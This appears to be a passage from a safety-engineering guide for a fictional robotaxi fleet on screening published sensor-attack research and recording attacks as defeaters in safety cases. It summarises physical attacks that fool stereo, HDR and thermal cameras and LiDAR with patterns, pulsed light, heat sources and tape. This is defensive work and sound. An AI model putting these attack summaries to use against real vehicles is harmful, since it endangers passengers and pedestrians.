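Three papers on deceiving stereo cameras went to three different conferences within about a year. *DepthVanish* went to NeurIPS and Zhao and colleagues' paper on a car texture went to AAAI, both general AI conferences. *Illusion of Depth*, by Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), went to ACM CCS, a security conference, so a security team that followed only security conferences would have missed the other two.

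A company could divide the reading like this:

| Source | What it offers | How often | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, a preprint server (security and computer vision listings) | Often the earliest public version | Weekly | Perception engineer |
| Security conferences (USENIX Security, VehicleSec, NDSS, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P) | Reviewed papers, demos and posters | When each programme and its papers appear | Security engineer |
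| Vision and AI conferences (CVPR, ICCV, ECCV, NeurIPS, AAAI) | Attacks on detection and depth models | When each programme and its papers appear | Perception engineer |
| Sensor and software suppliers | Whether a component uses the affected method | As notices arrive, plus a direct question when a paper raises one | Engineer responsible for the sensor |
| Auto-ISAC, the car industry's group for sharing threat information | Warnings from other member companies | As they arrive | Security engineer |
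| Reports from researchers | Warning before publication | Within one working day | Security contact, with a perception engineer |
| Newsletters and university press releases | A check on the other sources | Monthly | Anyone on the team |

Preprints matter because they save time. *Illusion of Depth* went online on 14 September 2026, about two months before its conference slot in November. If the company had waited for the conference, the fictional fleet would have driven at least 4.8 million km in the meantime. Newsletters are slower than preprints. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight*, covered a September paper on 19 October. Another issue, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026), came out seven weeks after the conference talk it describes. Newsletters are still worth reading, because if a paper appears there but not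 in the company's own log, the weekly search has a gap.

Following particular research groups also helps. Sara Rampazzi of the University of Florida and Takeshi Sugawara of the University of Electro-Communications in Japan co-wrote both the stereo paper and a 2026 paper on thermal cameras, so an alert for their new work would have flagged both.

The person who runs the weekly search has to understand perception software. A title may mention only a processing step, such as "temporal HDR fusion", and a reader who doesn't know whether the fleet's cameras do that will skip the paper. In the fictional company, a perception engineer searches every Monday and then spends half an hour with a security engineer and the owner of the safety case. They log every paper they find, including those they reject. A deputy takes over during holidays. A language model can do the first sort, but a named person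 should sign each rejection.

The candidate papers that Khan and colleagues collected for their review average about 18 a year. A weekly search that includes unreviewed preprints will find more, but two or three people can probably keep up.

### Early warning from researchers

Researchers who find a weakness often tell the affected company before they publish (coordinated disclosure). USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Call for Papers* asks authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to explain what they have done about it, such as telling vendors, and the programme committee may reject a paper that gives too little evidence of this. Submissions closed on 24 February 2026 and the symposium opened on 10 August, so a company told at submission would have had more than five months' notice. The organisers would not have warned a company that the researchers hadn't contacted, because they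 keep accepted papers confidential until publication.

The arrangement works less well for perception attacks than for software flaws. Researchers who have tested five open-source stereo models may not know which robotaxis use similar ones, so they may not know whom to tell. A company can make itself easier to find by publishing a security contact and stating that it welcomes reports about sensors and perception, including reports that don't involve its own products. The staff who receive these reports also need to know how to handle them. A form that requires a product name and version number will turn away researchers whose findings aren't tied to a specific product.

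### Why vulnerability databases miss perception attacks

Security teams usually learn about new flaws from vulnerability databases. The best known is the CVE list, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. An entry normally names a product and the affected versions, so a company can automatically check it against an inventory of the software in its vehicles. The company typically fixes the flaw by updating to a newer version.

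A striped pattern that confuses stereo matching doesn't fit this format. The weakness lies in a method that many products share, there may be no faulty line of code, and every version of a product may be affected. If the researchers tested only academic models, there is also no vendor to request an entry. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles vulnerability reports, published a note on adversarial attacks against machine learning, but it covered any classifier trained by the most common method. That includes too many products for the note to help identify a particular one.

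The company should keep checking vulnerability databases, since an attack on a sensor's firmware may well get an entry. But the lack of an entry for its LiDAR model is almost no evidence that nobody can spoof that LiDAR.

### Four papers from 2026

*Illusion of Depth* reports that simple repeating patterns can make a real obstacle seem nearer or farther than it is. Such patterns contain several places that look alike to the stereo matching software. The paper traces the weakness to the cameras' pixel sampling and calibration. Designing the patterns required no machine learning.

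The distance formula gives the size of the error that a wrong match causes. With the fictional fleet's cameras, an obstacle 30 m away produces a shift of about 33 pixels between the two images. If the software picks a match 10 pixels too low, it places the obstacle at 43 m. If the match is 10 pixels too high, it places the obstacle at 23 m. A matching error of a given size therefore changes the distance more when it makes the obstacle appear farther away than when it makes it appear closer. The researchers' measurements fit this pattern. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer.

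The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, making part of the car seem closer than it was. They tested the attack on two widely used matching algorithms, three neural networks, a second commercial camera (the Intel RealSense D435) and SGM-DDC, a model that fuses stereo images with LiDAR. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The evidence for speeds up to 40 km/h comes from CARLA, a driving simulator.

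Existing defences did not stop the attack. The researchers propose a new one that uses the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false depths. A company can't assume it already has this defence, and adding it would mean changing the perception software.

Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the same errors can occur naturally, for example at a fence with regular stripes. That makes the paper harder to dismiss, because a company can't rely on attackers being rare if ordinary street furniture can cause the same errors. However, *DepthVanish* found that repeating an optimised texture worked poorly when deployed as a physical patch, and even its improved patches caused smaller depth errors in physical tests than in digital ones. The two papers used different patterns and set-ups, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that results depend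 heavily on such details.

The second paper, *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026), concerns high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which helps cameras capture scenes that are partly bright and partly dark. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, on the assumption that the light stays steady throughout. The researchers broke that assumption by aiming a pulsed light at the camera. Depending on the camera, the merged image came out too dark, too bright or short of contrast.

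The researchers tested eight camera platforms. The effect was strongest on an iPhone 16 Pro, where half the frames became extremely dark, and on a Wyze home security camera, where a third did. The attack triggered the Wyze camera's low-visibility response in all ten trials, while steady light and randomly timed flashes of the same kind did not trigger it in any of ten trials each, which distinguishes the new effect from ordinary dazzle.

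The evidence for vehicles comes from a stationary outdoor test of a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source OpenPilot software. In 23 per cent of frames the area around a traffic cone darkened severely, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by as much as 90.8 per cent. OpenPilot's display also stopped showing either a planned path or a blocked one, but Domeke and colleagues do not attribute this to any particular part of the software. The attack needs a clear line of sight, and in simulations it worked best at short range, in low light and with the source pointing almost straight at the camera. It does not apply to cameras that capture the whole brightness range at once.

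The earlier *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reported a test in which a laser shining into a camera hid a stop sign from the detection software, and HDR made the sign detectable again. A company that switched on HDR to counter laser blinding may now have made its cameras vulnerable to pulsed light. A new paper can therefore reopen a question the company thought it had settled.

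*The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026), presented at the NDSS security conference in February, covers attacks on thermal cameras. These cameras detect body heat, so they help find pedestrians at night and in fog. The researchers examined three models and found weaknesses in how the cameras adjust contrast, recalibrate themselves and focus heat through the lens. A commercially available heat source near the road or on the vehicle ahead was enough to exploit these weaknesses, and people nearby would not see anything.

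The contrast weakness cut average precision, a standard score for detection software, by 50 per cent for pedestrians and by 45 per cent for software that fuses thermal and ordinary images. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the software missed pedestrians in up to 100 per cent of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91 per cent. Some false obstacles appeared minutes after the attack ended, when the heat source could already be gone. The researchers' countermeasure reduced the 50 per cent loss to 4 per cent. Of the four papers, this one has the strongest evidence from moving vehicles, but it matters only to fleets with thermal cameras. The paper lists Zoox and Nuro among the companies that have used them.

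The fourth paper, by researchers from Munich, came out at VehicleSec in August. It describes a "perspective-shift" attack on both LiDAR and cameras. According to Laskov, the attacker has to put a specific kind of tape over the sensor, which requires touching the vehicle but not opening it. Laskov's summary includes no success rates, distances or speeds. A company needs those details to judge the attack, so someone has to read the paper.

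Tape, like the lens damage studied in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, stays with one vehicle until somebody notices it, whereas a pattern at a busy junction could affect every robotaxi that passes. One taped vehicle is 0.2 per cent of the fictional fleet, which limits the total harm but does not protect the people in or around that vehicle.

### Five questions for each paper

Half a day is usually enough for a first decision on a paper if the company asks the same questions each time:

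1. Does the fleet use this kind of sensor or algorithm? The answer should concern the mechanism the attack exploits, whatever the product is called. For the HDR paper, the company has to find out whether its cameras merge successive exposures. Camera processing is often proprietary, so it may have to ask the supplier.
2. Which claim would be false if the result carried over? The reader names the claim by its number. If no claim fits but the outcome is dangerous, the safety case may have a gap.
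3. What access, equipment and skill does the attack need? An attacker might have to touch the vehicle, stand within sight of it or only leave an object by the road. It also matters whether the researchers released code or designs.
4. How far did the test go? Altered images are the weakest evidence. A physical test of a single sensor is better, and a complete driving system that reacts on a moving vehicle is better still. The reader should also note what the researchers compared the attack with.
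5. How bad is the outcome? Hitting a pedestrian is worse than stopping for nothing, but a sudden stop in fast traffic can also injure people.

The company then closes the paper with a written reason, waits for a specific missing fact, or starts a full analysis. Every wait needs a named person and a date, or papers will in effect be closed without anyone saying so.

If an attack could have severe consequences but the evidence for it is thin, it is better to put the paper on hold than to close it, and to set an alert for follow-up work by the same group. Researchers often publish a digital result first and a physical one later, sometimes at another conference.

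For the fictional fleet, which has stereo cameras and LiDAR but no thermal cameras, the four papers come out as follows:

| Paper | Fleet uses it? | Claim at stake | Access | Furthest test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Illusion of Depth* | Yes | C2, perhaps C3 | Pattern in view of the cameras | Real-world driving test | Full analysis now |
| *Lights, Camera, Attack* | Depends on the type of HDR | C2 | Line of sight | Stationary driver-assistance device | Ask the camera supplier, answer due in two weeks |
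| *The Heat is On* | No | None | Heat source near the road or on a vehicle ahead | Driving at up to 40 km/h | Close; reopen if the fleet adds thermal cameras |
| Perspective-shift paper | Yes | C2, perhaps C4 | Contact with the sensor | Not in Laskov's summary | Read the paper this week |

The tape attack deserves more attention than its short description suggests. C4, which rules out anyone making both ranging sensors wrong at once, could be false if the right tape is easy to buy and someone can apply it to both sensors on the same vehicle. Fusion might detect the problem if the two errors disagree, but C4 as worded would still be false, and C3 doesn't help when both sensors are wrong.

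### Rating how feasible an attack is

ISO/SAE 21434 lets a company choose between several ways of rating attack feasibility. The simplest uses only the attacker's route to the target, so attacks over a network rate high and attacks that need physical access rate very low. The very low rating makes sense when an attacker has to open a car and connect a laptop, but it makes little sense for a printed pattern, which is physical yet requires no access to the vehicle.

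The method based on attack potential suits perception attacks better. It gives points for each obstacle the attacker faces, so a lower total means an easier attack. In the standard's example scheme, a total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The fictional company might score the stereo attack as follows, before and after publication:

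| Factor | Before the paper | After the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 30, very low | 14, medium |

Publication has raised the attack's rating by two levels, mostly because an attacker no longer has to discover the method. The new total of 14 is at the edge of a band. If the company judged the window of opportunity easy, worth 1 point instead of 4, the total would fall to 11 and the rating would rise to high.

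There is a good case for doing so. People who score this factor tend to think about how long an attacker has access to the vehicle, but robotaxis follow public roads and often return to the same streets, so an attacker can choose a place and wait. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, rated two similar threats as medium: a crafted object placed in the scene, because it needs physical access, and a misleading sticker on a vehicle, because it needs physical proximity. Neither requirement is much of a barrier on a public street. They still rated the overall risk of both as high because the possible harm is severe.

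The points also don't measure how reliably an attack works. A projector counts as standard equipment whether the pattern fools the cameras nine times in ten or once in a thousand, and whether or not the attacker has to aim it at a moving car. The company should record the success rate and test conditions next to the score. Otherwise an attack that needs few resources but hardly ever works can outrank one that needs more but nearly always works.

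Feasibility ratings also don't work for accidental triggers such as a striped fence. They assess an attacker's expertise, budget and window of opportunity, so they can't measure how often the fleet will meet such a fence. Safety engineers instead rate a hazard by how severe it is, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and whether a driver could regain control. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, the company can't claim credit for a driver who might step in. Pavlitska and colleagues propose carrying out the security and safety analyses together. *Illusion of Depth* is a good example of why, because the security team can estimate who might project a pattern while the safety team estimates how many fences there are.

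### Screening *Illusion of Depth* for the fictional fleet

The fleet's cameras are different models from the ZED2 and RealSense, but they also rely on stereo matching, and the attack worked on both conventional algorithms and neural networks. The company therefore has no reason, based on how the attack works, to rule the paper out.

C2 is the claim most obviously at risk. It allows an error of up to 2 m within 60 m, and the largest displacement on the ZED2 was ten times that limit. The company can't assume its cameras would be off by the same amount, but they would have to perform far better than the ZED2 to meet the claim.

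C4 isn't affected, because the pattern deceives only the cameras. The LiDAR should still be right, so the safety argument depends on C3, the claim that fusion corrects one bad sensor. Before relying on C3, the reader should look up how SGM-DDC performed in the paper's tests. If the pattern misled that model despite its LiDAR input, C3 needs checking too. The result would not settle whether C3 holds for a fleet with a different fusion design, such as late fusion, which might handle disagreement between the sensors differently.

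The consequences depend on the direction of the error. At 40 km/h a vehicle covers about 11 m a second, so an obstacle that seems 20 m too far away could delay braking by 1.8 seconds, which is enough to cause a collision and would make C1 false. In the driving test, however, the vehicle braked in an emergency because an obstacle seemed too close. The test shows that a false distance can pass through a complete driving system and change what the vehicle does, but it doesn't show a collision. None of the fleet's four claims covers braking without cause, and the reader should report that gap along with the threat to C2.

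The paper warrants a full analysis straight away because the equipment is ordinary, the feasibility rating is medium or high, and fences may produce the same error without any attacker. The company should file it with *DepthVanish* and the car texture from Zhao and colleagues, since all three challenge C2 and the same engineers can examine them together.

### How screening goes wrong

A company can reasonably reject a paper if the attack needs something its fleet lacks. For example, the fleet may have no thermal cameras, or its cameras may capture the whole brightness range at once. It isn't enough that the fleet doesn't use the same stereo camera, such as a ZED2, or that the researchers tested a different model. Researchers rarely have access to a robotaxi company's software, so rejecting papers for testing a different model would rule out almost every paper. An attack may not carry over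 to commercial vehicles, but that has to be determined by testing.

A quick way to catch bad rejections is to have someone who didn't make the decision review a few every quarter. They should be able to tell from the log alone which missing component or condition makes the attack irrelevant. If they can't, the paper goes back for screening.

The opposite mistake is to accept every paper for full analysis. Suppose 18 papers arrive in a year, each takes one engineer four weeks, and the engineer has 46 working weeks. The papers need 72 weeks, so at least six are unfinished at the end of the first year, and the backlog grows by about as much every year after that. If the engineer starts several at once, even fewer get finished. Screening each paper for half a day and fully analyzing only six reduces the total to about 26 weeks.

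Urgent papers are also easy to miss in a long queue. If the company works through papers in order of arrival, *Illusion of Depth* could wait months behind attacks on sensors the fleet doesn't have. The team should order the queue by the safety claim each paper challenges and the severity of the outcome, and limit how many analyses are open at once. When a more serious paper arrives, someone has to decide which analysis to pause and write down why. Reporting the age of the oldest undecided paper to management every month also helps, because the team can read many papers without reaching any decisions.

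## Recording an attack as a defeater and tracing which claims it affects

*Illusion of Depth* passed the fictional company's screening, so the company's engineers now record the attack as a defeater in the safety case, trace which claims depend on the one it challenges, and write down their decision and reasons. The record has to make sense on its own, because someone who reopens it in three years may never have met the people who wrote it.

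### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing the conclusion without showing that it is false. In Pollock's best-known example, an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on the object removes that reason, although the object may still be red. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this distinction to safety cases.

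John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein use a third type, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to doubt the evidence. Their method, eliminative argumentation, builds confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and eliminating them one by one. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write confidence as i|n, where i is the number of doubts eliminated and n is the number identified.

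Suppose the company had identified 12 doubts about C2, its claim about stereo distance, and eliminated them all. Its confidence in C2 would be 12|12. *Illusion of Depth* adds a doubt that hasn't been eliminated, so confidence drops to 12|13. The notation only counts doubts, so it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one, and 12|13 doesn't mean that C2 is 92 per cent likely to be true.

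Attack papers can supply all three types:

- **Rebutting:** Bhupathiraju and colleagues produced distance errors far larger than C2 allows, which is a reason to believe that C2 is false.
- **Undermining:** Suppose the company had trained its depth software on images from scratched lenses and used the test results as evidence that the software now copes. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, the researchers got past this kind of training by designing new scratches against the retrained model. The company's results may be accurate, but they show resistance only to the old scratches.
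- **Undercutting:** If an attacker could produce the matching false data of Khan and Hasan on the road, agreement between the cameras and the LiDAR would no longer show that an object is real, even when the company is right about what each sensor reported.

Identifying a defeater's type helps in choosing the repair. A rebutting defeater may require a change to the vehicle or the claim. An undermining defeater may need only a better test. An undercutting defeater requires another premise or a different argument.

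A paper can also supply more than one type. *Illusion of Depth* rebuts C2 and undermines the track tests behind it, as a measure recommended by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, makes clear. The measure compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

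Suppose the cameras measured every obstacle on the test track correctly, and the company thought this result 99 per cent likely if C2 was true and 1 per cent likely if it was false. The ratio of these probabilities is 99 and its base-10 logarithm is about 2, which is strong support. But if C2 is false only for obstacles with repeating patterns, and the track had none, the cameras would have passed anyway. The probability of the result if C2 is false is then perhaps 98 per cent, and the logarithm is about 0.004. The support falls, even though the test data haven't changed, because the engineers have learned of a way for C2 to be false that the test could not have detected.

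### How an unresolved doubt spreads through a safety case

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has strict rules for how a defeater affects the claims above it. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim is true if everything it rests on is true, and unsupported if anything it rests on is unsupported. A defeater makes its target unsupported, along with every claim above it up to the top claim, until someone refutes the defeater or formally accepts the risk. This applies even if the defeater is a doubt that nobody has investigated.

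The rules don't mark the higher claims false, because the failure of C2 doesn't prove them false. C1, the claim that the vehicle does not hit obstacles, can still hold if the LiDAR corrects the cameras.

Reviewers can also attach challenges to a Goal Structuring Notation diagram, but Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the wider effect of those challenges is left to expert judgement. A minor doubt therefore need not leave the whole safety case unsupported, but two experts may disagree about which claims it affects. The Assurance 2.0 rules prevent anyone from overlooking a doubt by assuming that it doesn't affect higher-level claims.

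### Defeater Cards

Both approaches need a readable record of each defeater. In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues proposed a standard form for this, the Defeater Card. They reviewed 46 papers, some from related fields such as AI auditing, and derived 16 criteria for good documentation. The criteria fall into five themes:

- where the defeater came from
- whether an outsider could audit the work
- why the defeater matters and where it applies
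- how sound the mitigation is
- how the argument for and against it developed

The card turns these criteria into six questions. *What* identifies the challenged item and the source. *Why* covers the rationale, assumptions and severity. *Who* covers the people's expertise and any automated tools they used. *When* covers the trigger, its frequency and the phase of the product's life. *Where* gives the component and operating conditions. *How* covers monitoring, mitigation and its limits, and the remaining risk.

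Gohar and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a drone's collision-avoidance system and one for a molecular circuit made of DNA, and published 12 more from seven systems. The examples show that the form can fit very different products, but the researchers leave user studies to future work. Nobody has yet shown that engineers who use the cards find more problems or make better decisions than those who don't.

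The drone card also shows that a complete form can contain mistakes. It lists the challenged claim as C3.2, while the paper's text labels it G1.2. The description mentions radar clutter and blocked views, but the listed mitigation only stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. A reviewer should therefore check that the claim number refers to the right claim and that the mitigation addresses the problems described.

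### A card for *Illusion of Depth*

The fictional company needs two cards for this paper, because different tests will settle the challenges to C2 and C3. C3 is the claim that fusion corrects one wrong ranging sensor. Suppose the company's evidence for it comes from tests that added random errors to the camera distances. The cards appear side by side here:

| Field | D1, against C2 | D2, against C3 |
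|---|---|---|
| Type, date, status | Rebutting; 21 September 2026; open | Undermining; 21 September 2026; open |
| What: challenged item | Stereo distance within 60 m is right to within 2 m | The fault tests that support C3 |
| What: description | A repeating pattern makes a real obstacle seem up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer (ZED2 camera) | A pattern may cause a steady, plausible error, but the tests used random ones |
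| What: source | Bhupathiraju and colleagues | The same paper, which includes a stereo-LiDAR fusion model |
| Why: rationale | C2 has no exception for patterned surfaces | Software that filters out random errors may accept a steady one |
| Why: assumption to check | The fleet's matching software has the same weakness | Fusion gives weight to a confident camera distance |
| Why: severity | Late braking, or sudden braking in front of other traffic | High, because C1 depends on C3 whenever C2 fails |
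| Who | Perception and security engineers; no automated tools | The same, plus a fusion engineer |
| When | In service, when a pattern is in view, whether deliberate or accidental; frequency unknown | As D1 |
| Where | Stereo matching; all roads in the ODD until tests narrow this | Fusion software; same roads |
| How: possible mitigation | Software that recognises repeated patterns and rejects the wrong match | Use the LiDAR distance when the sensors disagree by more than 2 m |
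| How: reliability | Researchers tested their version in simulation and on a real vehicle, but not on this fleet's cameras | Not tested |
| How: limits | May discard correct distances near ordinary fences | Little help where the LiDAR gets few returns |
| How: residual risk | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed |
| Reassess early if | Someone reports the attack on similar cameras | Someone reports a pattern that also affects LiDAR |

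Several entries draw on the University of Florida's account of the research. According to that account, a small, well-placed pattern can also be enough. An inspector who looks only for fully covered vehicles could therefore miss the attack.

The assumptions are probably the most useful entries, because each suggests something to test. For example, if the fleet's matching software doesn't have the weakness, D1 fails. The published template's guidance is to record people's expertise rather than their identities, which protects privacy, but the template has no field for an owner or a deadline. The company should add both fields so that someone is responsible for finishing the work on time.

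### Tracing the damage

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, set out a process for handling any challenge to a safety case, whether from a design change, a new regulation or new evidence. The company recognises the challenge, restates it in terms of specific items in the safety case, and follows the links between items to find what else it affects. It then decides on a repair and carries it out.

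The company first marks C2 as challenged and looks for the assumption that failed, which is that no obstacle has a surface pattern that confuses stereo matching. Nobody had written this assumption down, so the engineers add it to the safety case and link it to C2.

Next they follow the links upward. C2 supports C1, so they provisionally mark C1 as unsupported.

They then look for other claims that rest on the same evidence or assumption. These are easy to miss because they may be in a distant part of the safety case. For example, a routine might keep the LiDAR aligned by comparing its distances with those from the cameras. A patterned wall could then introduce an error into the LiDAR data as well, so the two sensors would be less independent than the safety case implies.

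Finally, the engineers look for claims that still hold because they have enough independent support. To show that C1 still holds, the safety case has to cover three situations: both the cameras and the LiDAR are right, only the cameras are right, and only the LiDAR is right. The first needs its own argument because two working systems can still interfere with each other. Bloomfield and colleagues reject the argument that a claim about a redundant system holds as long as either part works, because it would let a company argue the case for one sensor and ignore the other, although nobody knows in advance which one will be working.

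A patterned obstacle puts the vehicle in the situation where only the LiDAR is right. C1 survives if the company has good evidence for that situation, which depends on what it finds:

| Finding | Effect on C1 |
|---|---|
| Fusion uses the LiDAR distance when the sensors disagree, and tests with steady false distances confirm this | Survives |
| The tests of C3 used only random errors | Unsupported until the company repeats them with steady errors |
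| Fusion averages the two distances | Probably fails for some obstacles |
| The alignment routine can pass camera errors to the LiDAR | Unsupported until the company separates the two |
| The LiDAR gets too few returns from dark obstacles beyond 40 m | Survives at shorter range, unsupported beyond it |
| The same object also deceives the LiDAR | Unsupported, and C4 is false if the object is easy to obtain |

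A second sensor isn't enough to correct a false distance if the system averages the two readings. If an obstacle is 30 m away and the cameras place it at 50 m, an equal average with a correct LiDAR distance gives 40 m. At 40 km/h, the remaining 10 m error could delay braking by 0.9 seconds.

Even if C1 still holds, the vehicle may have less margin than before. Suppose the cameras and the LiDAR each get the distance of one obstacle in 10,000 dangerously wrong, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong for one obstacle in 100 million. The cameras are nearly always wrong about a patterned obstacle, so both sensors are wrong for about one patterned obstacle in 10,000. If one obstacle in a million has such a pattern, the overall rate at which both are wrong rises by about 1 per cent. If fences and railings raise the share to one in 1,000, the overall rate is about 11 times the original.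 The number of striped fences in the ODD could therefore affect this rate more than the number of attackers does.

Tracing upward from existing claims can't reveal a missing one. To close the gap found during screening, the company has to add a fifth claim, that the vehicle does not brake hard without cause, and attach a defeater to it.

Tracing can also flag too many claims. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reviewed published methods for updating safety cases and found that they flag more items than a change affects. It also found that companies still do the work by hand, which is expensive and prone to error. A few extra flags do no harm with four claims, but in a safety case with thousands of items, engineers may start to dismiss flags without reading them. The company should therefore record why it cleared each one.

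### Recording the decision

A defeater's disposition is the recorded decision on it. Each disposition needs different supporting information, and each needs a re-evaluation trigger, which is an observable event that would make the company review the decision.

| Disposition | What the record must contain | Possible re-evaluation triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Evidence that the defeater does not hold for this fleet, with the versions and conditions tested | New cameras or matching software; a stronger form of the attack |
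| Mitigated | The change, evidence that it works, its limits and the remaining risk | A paper that defeats the fix; an update to the same software |
| Accepted as residual risk | Likelihood, severity, reasons, who accepted the risk and when the acceptance expires | Published attack code; cheaper equipment; suspected use on the road |
| Open | Owner, deadline, evidence needed and any interim measures | The deadline; new evidence that the outcome is worse |

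To refute a defeater, a company has to challenge something the defeater depends on, for instance by showing that its matching software handles repeated patterns differently. Reasserting that C2 is true isn't enough. Neither is trying the attack once and failing, because the engineers may have printed the pattern badly. Under Assurance 2.0, a failed attempt would leave the defeater unsupported, not false.

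The evidence for the status **mitigated** should include an attempt to defeat the fix by someone who knows how it works. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, removing lens flare from the images reduced the depth error but risked removing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error worse. Mitigation rarely removes all the risk. The example card for the DNA circuit is marked "mitigated" but still lists temperature sensitivity as a residual risk.

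A company can also mitigate a defeater by rewording the claim, but this approach needs more scrutiny. If C2 were reworded to exclude obstacles with repeating patterns, D1 would no longer apply to it, but the vehicle would be no safer and C2 would no longer support C1 for those obstacles. The trace therefore has to start again from the reworded claim.

Once the company has changed the safety case, an old defeater may no longer make sense alongside the new version. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping it as a comment that explains the original problem and the fix. The company can also rewrite it as a refuted challenge to the new version. Both records show the next engineer with the same worry how the company dealt with it.

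When the company accepts a defeater as residual risk, the Assurance 2.0 rules treat the defeater as false, so the claims above it become true again, just as they would if the company had refuted it. A manager who looks only at the status of C1 can't tell whether the defeater was accepted or refuted. The company should therefore list accepted risks separately and review them together, since ten risks that are each tolerable may not be tolerable in total.

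How to manage defeaters that keep arriving after deployment is an open problem. Bloomfield and colleagues expect active defeaters to be temporary and to arise mainly while a safety case is being developed or assessed, but the safety case for a fleet in service keeps acquiring new ones. If the fictional company fully analyses six papers a year, one after another, and each takes four weeks, C1 could be unsupported for 24 weeks of the year. People may then stop treating "unsupported" as a warning, or avoid logging defeaters so that the safety case looks complete.

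*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models, addresses part of this problem by arguing that the process should allow for threats discovered after deployment and deal with the most significant defeaters first. The company can leave C1 marked as unsupported and add a severity and a deadline to distinguish urgent doubts from minor ones.

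People can manipulate the result through severity ratings. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company leaves out or misclassifies defeaters to make its safety case look stronger. A long list of easily refuted defeaters can have the same effect. An assessor can compare the list of defeaters with the log of screened papers and ask what happened to each paper that went to full analysis.

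### Using language models to find defeaters

Language models can propose defeaters for a claim, which people then review. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) found that the model could work with the notation of eliminative argumentation and produce different types of defeater. *CoDefeater* (2024) found that models could identify both known defeaters and plausible new ones for two systems, including a small drone. It was a feasibility study and did not assess how well models handle any particular notation. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, describes practical experience with this approach.

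These results come from models several generations old, so current ones probably do better. But the two 2024 studies tested whether models could think of objections to a safety case, whereas a robotaxi company needs to know whether a model can read a new attack paper and identify the claims it threatens.

The company could use its own records to test how well a model finds defeaters. It could give the model 30 papers that its engineers have already analysed, without their conclusions, and count how many of the recorded defeaters the model finds. It should also count the false alarms. If a model proposes 30 defeaters for each of 18 papers a year, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 180 hours a year. That may be worthwhile if the model finds one serious defeater that the engineers missed. Models may be most useful for finding shared assumptions, since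 they can compare a paper with thousands of items that no engineer would reread.

### Safety cases that update themselves

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which draw directly on data from the system in service. In their approach, a company identifies where the safety case is uncertain, monitors data related to those points, analyses how the data affect its confidence in the case, and responds by changing the system or the safety case.

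*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed framework, in which engineers attach monitors to individual claims. If a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, or that confidence in a claim has fallen below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. An impact analysis then classifies claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers decide what to redo first based on how critical each claim is and how much new evidence would cost.

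Most of this is still a design. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built the part used before deployment and demonstrated it on a scenario in which a robot inspects a nuclear storage site. Their software regenerates parts of the safety case when one verification tool's results change, but engineers still link the other tool's results by hand. They report no measurements of how well the monitoring would work in service.

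Gohar and colleagues are partly right to object that such frameworks need triggers specified in advance. In the 2025 framework, reassessment after deployment starts when the system changes, such as through a software update, or when the monitors raise persistent alerts. The publication of *Illusion of Depth* would therefore not trigger a reassessment.

However, a monitor can detect an effect whose cause no one foresaw. If the fictional company monitors how often its cameras and LiDAR disagree by more than 2 m, a patterned obstacle will probably show up in the data, but only after a vehicle has encountered one and only if the sensors disagree. In Khan and Hasan's simulated attack, the sensors agree, so this monitor would not detect it.

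The company can also make publication a trigger. It can set a rule in advance to reopen the challenged claim whenever a paper passes screening, even though it can't know the paper's content beforehand. The 2025 framework already uses incident reports and monitor logs to start an impact analysis, and defeater cards could be added to those inputs.

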